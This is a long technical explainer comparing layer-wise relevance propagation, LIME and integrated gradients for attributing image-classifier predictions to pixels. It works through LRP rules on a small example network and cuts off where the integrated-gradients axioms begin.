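# Layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and integrated gradients compared for explaining image classifiers

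## What it means to attribute a prediction to pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "scooter", "boat" or "husky". Most classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and reading those parameters does not reveal why a particular picture got its scores. Feature attribution is one way to explain a single prediction. It gives every pixel or region of the picture a number for how much it contributed.

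*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it, until all of it is assigned to pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline image, usually black, to the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which hides random sets of image regions, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, using the model's weights as the regions' scores.

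### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a color image as an array of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. A convolutional neural network takes only these numbers as input and processes them in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives values only from a small window of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share their weights, so the layer responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs.

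The usual nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation of Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, a ReLU neuron k computes

aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ),

where the aⱼ are the outputs, or activations, of the neurons below, the wⱼₖ are the weights and bₖ is the bias. Training sets the weights and biases. By the time anyone asks for an explanation they are fixed.

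The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because of that division, the probability of "boat" can rise just because the logit of another class fell. This is a good reason to explain the logit, which Montavon and colleagues treat as the evidence for the class. Sundararajan and colleagues instead define their method for an output between 0 and 1, and Ribeiro and colleagues explain the class probability, so two maps of the same image may differ only because they explain different outputs.

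The choice of which number to attribute also determines which question about classes the attribution answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". The second question is about the difference between two class scores. Fur texture may matter a great deal for that difference but hardly at all for telling a dog from a cat.

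The gradient of a logit f lists its derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ with respect to each input value xᵢ. Each derivative is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs are held fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in a single backward pass. As long as no neuron in a ReLU network switches between zero and a positive value, the network behaves as a linear function of the pixels, and the gradient is the list of that function's weights. If the image changes enough to switch a neuron, the weights change too.

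An attribution map is an array of scores with the same layout as the image, often with the scores for each pixel's three color channels added together. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raise the chosen output and blue for pixels that suppress it. Bach and colleagues interpret a positive score as evidence that the class is present and a negative score as evidence against it. The sign depends on the class, so a patch with a negative score for "husky" may well have a positive score for "shih-tzu".

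### Three questions behind one heatmap

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Elisha and colleagues go further and find no consensus on what attribution maps are for. Much of the problem is that readers can take the same map as an answer to at least three different questions: what the score is sensitive to, what it is composed of, and how it would change if part of the image were removed.

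Sensitivity describes how the output responds to small changes in the given image. A common version scores each pixel by the squared derivative, (∂f/∂xᵢ)². These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so Montavon and colleagues describe them as explaining the function's local slope rather than its value. The slope can be badly misleading about the value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the output of 1 is due entirely to x.

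The opposite mistake occurs in images. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a scooter in which the empty street gets high sensitivity, even though it gives little support to "scooter". The sensitivity is high because painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the scooter score.

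Composition concerns the score itself, and what made it reach this value and not zero. Here one wants numbers Rᵢ with Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x), so that the map divides up the whole score. On the scooter photograph, Samek and colleagues report that LRP, which aims at this kind of decomposition, marks only scooter-like structures. (They are largely the same people who invented LRP, and the comparison of the two pictures rests on what looks like a scooter to a person.)

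Removal tests the effect of larger changes. The researcher replaces a region with something neutral, runs the classifier again and records the drop in the score. Because a pixel can't be absent, the researcher has to choose a gray, black or blurred filler. The size of the region also affects the result. When Ancona and colleagues slid gray squares across an image, the resulting map highlighted the main subject only with the larger squares.

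Pixels can also have a large effect together even when each has little effect alone. On a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while blanking one pixel at a time gave it low scores. They then deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. The single-pixel ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect. They explain this by the combined effect of the central pixels.

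Even a clear drop in the score needs interpreting. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) gradually reveals an image alongside an altered copy and tracks the difference between their scores. A response of a given size may agree with the final difference, oppose it, or appear partway through and vanish once both images are fully visible. An audit of 72 models compared cases with nearly equal response size but different, independently measured behavior. Separating the three kinds of response identified the behavior in 96.4% of cases, while size alone identified it in 35.0%, about the rate expected from guessing among three options.

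### The linear case

The three questions are easiest to compare in a linear model, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. The sensitivity to pixel i is wᵢ, or wᵢ² or |wᵢ| in some versions, and is the same for every image because it does not depend on the pixel values. For composition, the model is already a sum with one term per pixel, so the natural contribution of pixel i is wᵢxᵢ. Removal gives the same number if zero is the baseline for absence, because setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ.

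Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how a weight differs from a contribution. Suppose that capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the weights and choose the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed more to the final $115,000 ($105,000 versus $10,000).

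For a linear model, weight times value is the same as gradient times input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that a method must return exactly this product on such a model if it satisfies completeness (scores sum to the change in output from the baseline), linearity (scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores) and sensitivity. The argument is short if sensitivity means that a pixel scores zero when the function does not depend on it. A linear model is a sum of one-pixel models. In each of these, the one relevant pixel must receive the whole change in output, and by linearity these scores add up to the scores for the full model.

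In a linear model, blackening any group of pixels lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. Ancona and colleagues prove that five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a basic form of LRP, have this property only when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. The property fails for a product such as f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, an example that Sarpong and Commey use. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so the two removal effects add up to 2, although there is only an output of 1 to divide between them.

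Even in the linear case, requiring scores to sum to the output does not ensure that they show which pixels raise the output and which lower it. Consider two pixels with values 4 and 3 and weights 1 and −1, so that the output is 1 and the contributions are +4 and −3. Bach and colleagues discuss a rule that would instead divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, giving scores of 4/7 and 3/7. These also sum to 1, but Bach and colleagues reject the rule because its scores no longer show that the second pixel lowers the output.

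The other difficulty is what a contribution means. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) construct data in which the first pixel holds the class signal plus a disturbance and the second holds only the disturbance. The weights 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly. With a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 3, the pixels are 4 and 3, and the second gets a score of −3 although it carries no information about the class by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such a pixel a suppressor variable and reports that LRP, integrated gradients and LIME all give importance to suppressors.

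Kindermans and colleagues regard this as a failure on the simplest possible network. Whether it is a failure depends on what the user wanted to know. The −3 is correct as the second pixel's contribution to the model's sum, since blackening that pixel would raise the output from 1 to 4, but it is a poor guide to where in the image the class information lies. It seems unfair to expect methods that work from a model and one image, without the statistics of the data, to locate that information, but people often read heatmaps as if they did.

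### A small network as the running example

One ReLU is enough to make things harder, and a network with two of them will serve as the example throughout. It has three input pixels, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, and two hidden units, meaning neurons between input and output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃) = 2

f = h₁ + h₂ = 3

A second version adds a bias of −0.5 to the first hidden unit, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) = 0.5 and f = 2.5. The bias does not come from any pixel, so the pixel scores can sum to 2.5 only if we assign the 0.5 reduction to one or more pixels. In their linear example, Bach and colleagues divide the bias evenly among all inputs, which is simple but does not depend on what any pixel contains.

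The pixels x₁ and x₃ each feed one hidden unit and raise its value. x₂ is harder to attribute because it lowers h₁ and raises h₂ by the same amount. Increasing x₂ from 1 to 1.1 lowers h₁ to 0.9 and raises h₂ to 2.1, so the output stays at 3. The output is also 3 when x₂ is set to 0. Sensitivity and removal therefore both give x₂ a zero, as they would a pixel with no connection to the output. But x₂ contributes −1 to h₁ and +1 to h₂, and a method that treats each unit separately won't necessarily cancel these contributions.

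The cancellation also depends on the image. Once x₂ exceeds 2, h₁ stays at zero and increasing x₂ further only raises the output, which reaches 4 at x₂ = 3.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

When two methods disagree about x₂, the map that looks more sensible may be the less faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and they warn against judging the first by the second. Their paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. If a network recognizes boats mainly by the water around them, a map that highlights the water is faithful, even though it will look wrong to most viewers. They would find a map that highlights the hull more convincing,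 but it would hide the network's reliance on the water.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlighting and make better decisions, though it has nothing to do with how the model works.

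The same objection applies to human labels. A box around the object marks where the evidence should be, but the network may have used something else.

Because any explanation simplifies the model, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that someone can always find a case where the explanation fails, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They also point out that heatmaps assume different parts of the input contribute independently, which is true of the linear model but not of x₁x₂.

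The word "faithful" remains somewhat ambiguous. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires an explanation to identify all image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. This requirement is close to the removal question and would leave x₂ off the map. Jacovi and Goldberg describe faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process, which is closer to composition. On that reading, a map that leaves x₂ blank omits two steps of the calculation.

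## How layer-wise relevance propagation traces a score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation works out how a score is composed by following the network's connections in reverse, using the weights and activations that produced the score, which are all still available after the prediction. During classification, neuron j feeds the amount aⱼwⱼₖ into neuron k. If that was half of everything k received, Bach and colleagues give j half of the credit for k, because in their view the backward messages "should reflect the messages passed during classification time".

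Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't need a baseline image to represent missing information or masked copies of the picture. It also works for neurons whose activation function has no derivative, because it divides up contributions without calculating how they would change.

Bach and colleagues illustrate signed scores with a network that recognizes handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy. In an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit gets strongly positive scores for both "2" and "6". The total for "6" is still negative because the arc at the top of the 2, which a 6 does not have, gets strongly negative scores for that class.

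### Conservation and messages

LRP sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron equal to its logit f(x) and then works down the network one layer at a time. The main constraint is conservation:

f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ,

where k runs over the neurons of one layer, j over those of the layer below, and i over the pixels. To enforce this, Bach and colleagues split the relevance of each neuron k into messages Rⱼ←ₖ, one for every neuron j that feeds it. The messages leaving k must add up to Rₖ, and the relevance of j is the sum of the messages arriving from all the neurons it feeds. If both conditions hold everywhere, no relevance appears or disappears between layers.

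Write zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ for the contribution of j to k. The simplest message formula, LRP-0, divides Rₖ in proportion to these contributions:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · Rₖ.

Relevance passes through the ReLU activation function unchanged, so the ReLU does not appear in the formula. The function affects the result only by setting aₖ, which influences how much relevance neuron k gets from the layer above.

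Conservation alone does not determine this formula. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, which they say different algorithms with different results may satisfy. They suggest narrowing the choice by requiring that an input with a larger positive contribution never gets a smaller share, but this still doesn't fix the exact values. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a reader can't tell from the label "LRP" alone which one produced a heatmap.

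### Seven ways to divide the same relevance

The example network shows how much the choice of rule matters. The hidden units h₁ and h₂ get relevance 1 and 2, their shares of the output. LRP-0 then passes 2 and −1 from h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to x₁ and x₂, and 1 and 1 from h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃) to x₂ and x₃. The resulting map is (2, 0, 1). LRP-0 includes both effects of x₂, but the map doesn't show them because −1 and +1 sum to zero.

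LRP-0 has trouble when large contributions nearly cancel. If x₂ rises to 1.99, h₁ falls to 0.01, yet h₁ still sends +2 to x₁ and −1.99 to x₂. These messages are about 200 times as large as the relevance they are supposed to divide. LRP-epsilon adds a small constant ε, with the sign of the sum, to the denominator:

Rⱼ←ₖ = zⱼₖ / (Σⱼ zⱼₖ + ε · sign(Σⱼ zⱼₖ)) · Rₖ.

With ε = 0.1, the two messages shrink to about +0.18 and −0.18. However, ε absorbs some relevance at every neuron, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

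The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by handling the two signs separately. With zⱼₖ⁺ for the positive contributions and zⱼₖ⁻ for the negative ones,

The αβ-rule calculates the relevance that neuron k passes back to neuron j in the previous layer as Rⱼ←ₖ = (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, and zⱼₖ⁺ and zⱼₖ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of neuron j's contribution to neuron k's input.

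Bach and colleagues wrote this rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, which only reverses the sign of β. Each fraction sums to 1 over the inputs, so the messages sum to (α − β)Rₖ = Rₖ. The parameters control how much negative relevance enters the map. On handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues found no negative relevance with α = 1, about 5% of the total with α = 2, and 30% with α = 3, where it began to appear in seemingly random places.

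Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative part and leaves the z-plus rule. In the example, h₁ now sends its whole relevance of 1 to x₁, h₂ again sends 1 each to x₂ and x₃, and the map is (1, 1, 1). A random walk gives the same numbers. It starts at the output and steps down to each input with a probability proportional to that input's positive contribution. The walk goes to h₁ and then x₁ a third of the time, and otherwise to h₂ and then to x₂ or x₃ with equal chances. It therefore ends at each pixel with probability 1/3, and multiplying this by the output of 3 gives each pixel a relevance of 1. Excitation Backprop, which other researchers built on such a walk, is the same rule.

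Montavon, Binder and colleagues introduced the gamma rule in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). It replaces each weight w with w + γ·max(0, w) and then divides relevance as LRP-0 does, so positive weights count for more. At γ = 0 it is the same as LRP-0, and as γ grows the result approaches that of z-plus. With γ = 1, the unit h₁ sends 4/3 to x₁ and −1/3 to x₂.

Two further rules are mainly for the layers next to the image. The flat rule ignores contributions altogether and divides a neuron's relevance evenly among its inputs. The bounded-pixel rule uses the fact that pixel values lie between a minimum l and a maximum h, which the rules designed for ReLU activations do not take into account. It replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ by

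xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢ·max(0, wᵢⱼ) − hᵢ·min(0, wᵢⱼ).

This measures how far the pixel is from the value that would lower neuron j's activation the most, which is l for a positive weight and h for a negative one. If pixels in the example range from 0 to 2, then x₂ = 1 receives some credit at h₁ because a value of 2 would have lowered h₁ further. For inputs without fixed limits, a variant divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

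The table applies each rule to the hidden units of the example, after LRP-0 at the output.

| Rule | Share of Rₖ that goes to input j | Scores of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | its contribution, divided by the sum of all contributions | 2, 0, 1 | 3 |
| LRP-epsilon (ε = 1) | the same, with ε added to the sum | 1, 0.17, 0.67 | 1.83 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | as LRP-0, with positive weights doubled | 1.33, 0.67, 1 | 3 |
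| z-plus | its positive contribution, divided by the sum of positive ones | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | twice its positive share minus its negative share | 2, 1, 2 | 5 |
| Flat | an equal share for every input | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 3 |
| Bounded-pixel (range 0 to 2) | distance from the worst pixel value, times weight size | 0.67, 1.33, 1 | 3 |

For the same network and image, x₂ has a score of zero under LRP-0 but the highest score of the three pixels under the flat rule. It ranks highest under the flat rule only because it feeds both hidden units.

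The alpha-beta total of 5 violates conservation. Because h₂ has no negative contributions, the rule has nothing to subtract and distributes 4 from a neuron that received only 2. An implementation has to treat such neurons separately or accept the surplus. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) states conservation as the condition that each column in the matrix of a layer's shares must sum to one. Most existing rules, including gamma, satisfy this. Alpha-beta does not when α − β differs from 1, but its columns all sum to the same constant, so each layer rescales the total without changing the proportions.

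### Biases, pooling and normalization

LRP-0 treats a bias as one more input, with an activation fixed at 1. In the example with a bias of −0.5, h₁ still passes 2 and −1 to the pixels, and the bias receives −0.5. The map doesn't show the bias's share, so it is still (2, 0, 1), which sums to 3, although the output is 2.5. The z-plus rule leaves out the negative bias along with every other negative contribution. The relevance of h₁, which the bias has reduced to 0.5, goes entirely to x₁, and the map (0.5, 1, 1) sums to the output.

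Published formulas treat positive biases differently. For a neuron ReLU(x + 1) with x = 1 and relevance 2, Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, include the bias in the denominator of the z-plus rule, so x gets 1 and the bias absorbs the other 1. Montavon and colleagues leave the bias out, so x gets 2. When positive biases are large, the first formula keeps much of the score from reaching the pixels, and the second gives pixels credit for a constant. Montavon and colleagues recommend training networks with zero or negative biases, which avoids the problem but doesn't help with a classifier that someone else has already trained.

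Batch normalization rescales a layer's values during training to keep them in a steady range. After training, it multiplies by a fixed number s and adds a fixed number t. A convolution with weights w and bias b followed by this step is the same as a convolution with weights sw and bias sb + t, so Samek and colleagues merge the two before applying LRP. The merged network gives identical predictions, but t is now part of the bias, so how a rule treats biases matters for normalized networks too.

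A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small window. Samek and colleagues send all the relevance to the input with that activation. Montavon and colleagues instead divide it among the inputs in proportion to their activations, so that the map does not change much when two close values, such as 5 and 4.9, swap rank. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

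Many newer networks also have residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output F(x). The natural approach is to treat the addition as a neuron with two inputs and divide relevance between x and F(x) in proportion to their values. In software, residual connections create an ordering problem. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which runs LRP on the graph of a network's elementary operations. Some operations must wait for an activation that a later step of the backward traversal will supply, and around a residual connection two branches can end up waiting for each other. DynamicLRP then relaxes the usual traversal order and passes the requests for missing values ahead.

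### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far look ad hoc. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon and other inventors of LRP try to derive some of them from a common principle, using deep Taylor decomposition.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and slope at a reference point x̃. If the function is zero there (x̃ is then called a root point), the approximation becomes a sum with one term per input:

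f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

Each term in the Taylor expansion is the difference between the input and the root point, multiplied by the slope. Good root points are hard to find for a whole deep network. A nearby root point may be an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person but gets a different score, so comparing the picture with it explains very little. One farther away may be unrelated to the picture. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time, where the function is a single ReLU.

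For the unit h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, different root points produce different rules. At the root point (0, 0), the terms are 1·(2 − 0) = 2 and −1·(1 − 0) = −1, which are the LRP-0 messages. Reducing only the excitatory input x₁ until the unit reaches zero gives the root point (1, 1) and the terms 1 and 0, as in z-plus. Moving from (2, 1) toward (0, 2), the corner of the pixel range where x₁ − x₂ is lowest, crosses zero at (4/3, 4/3) and gives 2/3 and 1/3, the bounded-pixel messages. LRP-epsilon corresponds to a reference point partway between the origin and the data, and gamma to another point where the unit switches off. The alpha-beta rule has such a derivation only in the z-plus case.

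Samek and colleagues regard this as a strength of LRP because it lets a designer choose a rule that suits the values a layer can take. It also gives a reason to prefer z-plus or gamma over LRP-0 in many layers, because those rules compare the actual activations with closer root points.

The method can continue to lower layers only if every hidden neuron's relevance has the form Rₖ = aₖcₖ, with cₖ positive and roughly constant. The output neuron satisfies this exactly. For lower layers, Montavon and colleagues argue that cₖ depends on any one activation only through two nested sums, which weaken this dependence. The sums do not weaken it much in a narrow layer. If x₁ were a hidden neuron in the example, z-plus would give it relevance x₁ − x₂, so its c would be (x₁ − x₂)/x₁. With x₂ = 1, c rises from 1/2 at x₁ = 2 to 2/3 at x₁ = 3.

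Sixt and Landgraf (2022) raise more basic doubts in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They prove that the first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, and point out that the usual formulas do not ensure this. In a small fully connected network, they found that many inputs had root points outside that region.

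Sixt and Landgraf also object to how much freedom the theory leaves in choosing root points. If the root points stay constant when the layer's input changes slightly, the decomposition takes much the same form as gradient times input, so the derivation adds little. If the root points can vary with the input, their derivatives enter the calculation, and Sixt and Landgraf show that a suitable choice of root points can then justify any explanation. They also note that no set of axioms singles out deep Taylor decomposition, whereas four axioms single out Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players.

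The one-neuron derivation still holds despite these objections, because h₁ is linear on its active side and z-plus does compare it with the point where it switches off. The objections apply to the claim that many such comparisons, stacked across layers, add up to a sound explanation of the whole network. Researchers have cited the theory as a reason to trust LRP heatmaps, but it does not seem able to support that. It is more useful as a description of what each rule compares a neuron with.

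### Why one rule for every layer fails

Early applications of LRP used the same rule throughout the network. LRP-0 works tolerably this way in shallow networks, but its maps become noisy in deep ones because of a problem known as shattered gradients. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, whose number can grow exponentially with depth. The score changes continuously from one piece to the next, but the gradient jumps. In a deep network the pieces are so small that the gradient at one image is a poor predictor of the gradient at an almost identical image. LRP-0 has the same problem because on ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient times input, apart from biases.

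The small example already contains a jump of this kind. When x₂ passes 2 and h₁ switches off, the LRP-0 map changes abruptly from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 1), moving all of x₁'s relevance to x₂, even though the output does not jump. The z-plus map reaches (0, 2, 1) gradually, because the relevance of h₁ shrinks to zero before h₁ switches off.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, tested VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁵ changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the maps of the other rules they tested by 0.06 to 0.11%. Montavon and colleagues had earlier moved a handwritten digit slowly across an image and recorded the total relevance in each quarter. The totals changed smoothly under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 but fluctuated strongly with squared gradients.

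A stable propagation rule can still fail to distinguish between classes. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) shows this by explaining VGG-16's scores for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" on a photograph containing both a cat and a dog. With alpha-beta in every layer, the two maps were clean but highlighted nearly the same areas. The rule tends to follow whatever features activate long chains of neurons, regardless of the class being explained. It also assumes positive activations, but a logit can be negative, in which case all the relevance sent back from it may have the wrong sign.

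The usual remedy is composite LRP, which assigns different rules to different depths:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-epsilon with a small ε (or LRP-0) preserves the difference between classes. There are only a few such layers, so gradient noise has little chance to build up.
- In the convolutional layers, alpha-beta with α = 1 or 2, or the gamma rule, favors positive contributions. Samek and colleagues argue that in a deep stack of convolutions the separate effect of each pixel is hard to determine, so it is more practical to credit groups of pixels jointly.
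- At the input, the flat or the bounded-pixel rule replaces rules that assume nonnegative activations.

On the cat-and-dog photograph, this combination separated the two animals. The user can also make the map coarser by extending the flat rule to higher layers. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the rule only to the lowest layers, the maps showed details such as the fur pattern, but applying it to all the convolutional layers produced a blurred patch over the animal.

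They report that this recipe became common because its maps looked better to people, and that they were the first to test it quantitatively, using boxes drawn around the objects. It is not the best choice for every network. For a model that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes, Samek and colleagues used z-plus in every layer of the image-processing part, because it had outperformed a composite there in an earlier quantitative test. They suggest trying z-plus throughout first on any new ReLU network, and searching over combinations of rules where an objective measure of quality exists. Such a search can produce maps that score better on that measure, but the scores then depend partly on what the measure rewards.

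### One modified backward pass

Applying a rule does not require handling millions of messages one by one. For z-plus, Montavon and colleagues reduce each layer to four steps:

1. Run the layer forward with its negative weights and its bias set to zero, which gives the sums zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺.
2. Divide the relevance of each upper neuron by its sum: sₖ = Rₖ/zₖ.
3. Send these ratios backward through the same positive weights: cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺sₖ.
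4. Multiply by the activations: Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ.

In the example, step 1 gives a sum of 2 for each hidden unit. The units' relevances are 1 and 2, so dividing them by the sums gives ratios of 0.5 and 1. Step 3 turns these ratios into (0.5, 1, 1), and multiplying by the pixel values (2, 1, 1) gives the map (1, 1, 1).

Step 3 is the same operation that backpropagation uses to compute gradients, so existing software can do most of the computation. Zennit, a library for attribution methods, computes composite LRP by combining its ordinary gradient routine with a list of rules that change what each layer passes back. As Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) explain in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, the chain rule expresses the gradient as a product of matrices of derivatives, one matrix per layer, and LRP replaces each derivative with a neuron's share of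 the relevance. This is why many surveys list LRP among the gradient-based methods. LRP is computed like a gradient, but except under LRP-0, the relevance values are not derivatives of the score multiplied by anything simple.

Montavon and colleagues estimate that layer-wise relevance propagation, including the forward pass, takes 3 times as much computation as a forward pass alone with the z-plus rule, 5 times with the general alpha-beta rule and 7 times with the bounded-pixel rule. VGG-16 needs 15.5 billion multiplications and additions to classify one image, so an explanation with z-plus takes about 46 billion. Samek and colleagues report that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second.

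*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives timings for a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. A plain gradient took 0.02 seconds per image, LRP's gamma rule took 0.08 seconds, and averaging the gradients from 50 noisy copies of the image took 1.12 seconds. KernelSHAP, which works from masked copies of the image as LIME does, took 6.71 seconds. LRP is fast, but someone must have access to the network's weights and write a suitable rule for each type of layer.

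### Refinements of 2025 and 2026

Much recent work deals with the freedom that Bach and colleagues left in the definition of LRP. Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow through the network that must satisfy conservation. Among all such flows, LRP is the one that matches a chosen reference pattern exactly, so the relative entropy between them (a measure of the difference between two distributions) is zero. Using the positive contributions of the forward pass as the reference gives the z-plus rule, and using the signed contributions gives LRP-0. The disagreement between the two rules is therefore a difference in reference pattern, but the user still has to choose the pattern, and the theorem provides no basis for preferring one.

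The same framework also leads to new rules, including one that sets α separately for each neuron. It divides the neuron's activation by the largest activation in its layer, so more active neurons send more of their relevance to their positive contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri tried this rule on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative. The z-plus rule lost part of the output, while the new rule conserved it and scored highest on their faithfulness test. The result is encouraging for networks that do not fit the usual assumptions, but it comes from one model and one kind of test.

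In an earlier paper, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the same two researchers instead gave up exact conservation (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025). They blame the poor maps of LRP-0 on division by sums close to zero. Their rule divides by the number of inputs, which is never close to zero, and has no parameters to tune. The scores add up to some multiple of the logit rather than the logit itself, so a user can compare pixels but cannot say what fraction of the logit a pixel supplied. The rule also still divides by small values at residual connections.

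*Playing the Network Backward* extends the random-walk picture of z-plus to the whole alpha-beta family, which deep Taylor decomposition could not derive. Two opposing players move backward from the output. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is picks an input and is more likely to pick one with a larger contribution. Crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A pixel's relevance is the output times the difference between the two players' weighted visits to that pixel. The constant ε gives players the option to leave the game, which they favor most at neurons with little supporting evidence.

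The game also has a temperature setting that the original rule lacks. Lowering it concentrates relevance on the strongest routes, and raising it spreads relevance over more of the context. On VGG-16 and the residual network ResNet-50, settings tuned for localization put more of the map on the labeled object than any competing method. But when the researchers deleted pixels in order of relevance, the standard epsilon rule did better on VGG-16 and the gamma rule on ResNet-50. They describe their results as "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities", and accept that other games might describe the same network differently.

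Binder and colleagues examine how many maps one must average to get a stable result when explaining several recolored or noisy versions of an image. For gradients, the number depends on the size of the network's weights, but the alpha-beta rule removes this dependence because dividing by the sum of contributions cancels the scale of the weights. With z-plus and the output relevance set to 1, every pixel score lies between 0 and 1. Their formula then implies that about 185 maps are enough to bring the average for a given pixel within 0.1 of its expected value with 95% probability. With α = 2 and β = 1, the bound on the range of scores quadruples with every added layer. It exceeds 3 billion for a network of 16 layers, which is too large for the formula to give a usable number of maps.

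## How integrated gradients adds up gradients from a baseline image

Layer-wise relevance propagation leaves the user to choose its rules, and experiments are not much help in choosing them. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing attribution methods in general. They could not think of an experimental test that separated a method's errors from the model's oddities or the effects of unnatural test images. For example, if deleting the top-ranked pixels lowers the score, the reason may just be that the network was never trained on pictures with holes in them.

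They therefore first wrote down properties, called axioms, that any reasonable attribution should have, and then looked for a method that has them. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for every network and every image, so no experiment is needed to check it. If a map still looks strange, the model may be the cause, and the method is less likely to be.

### What an attribution should satisfy

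The axioms compare an image x with a baseline x′, usually a black image:

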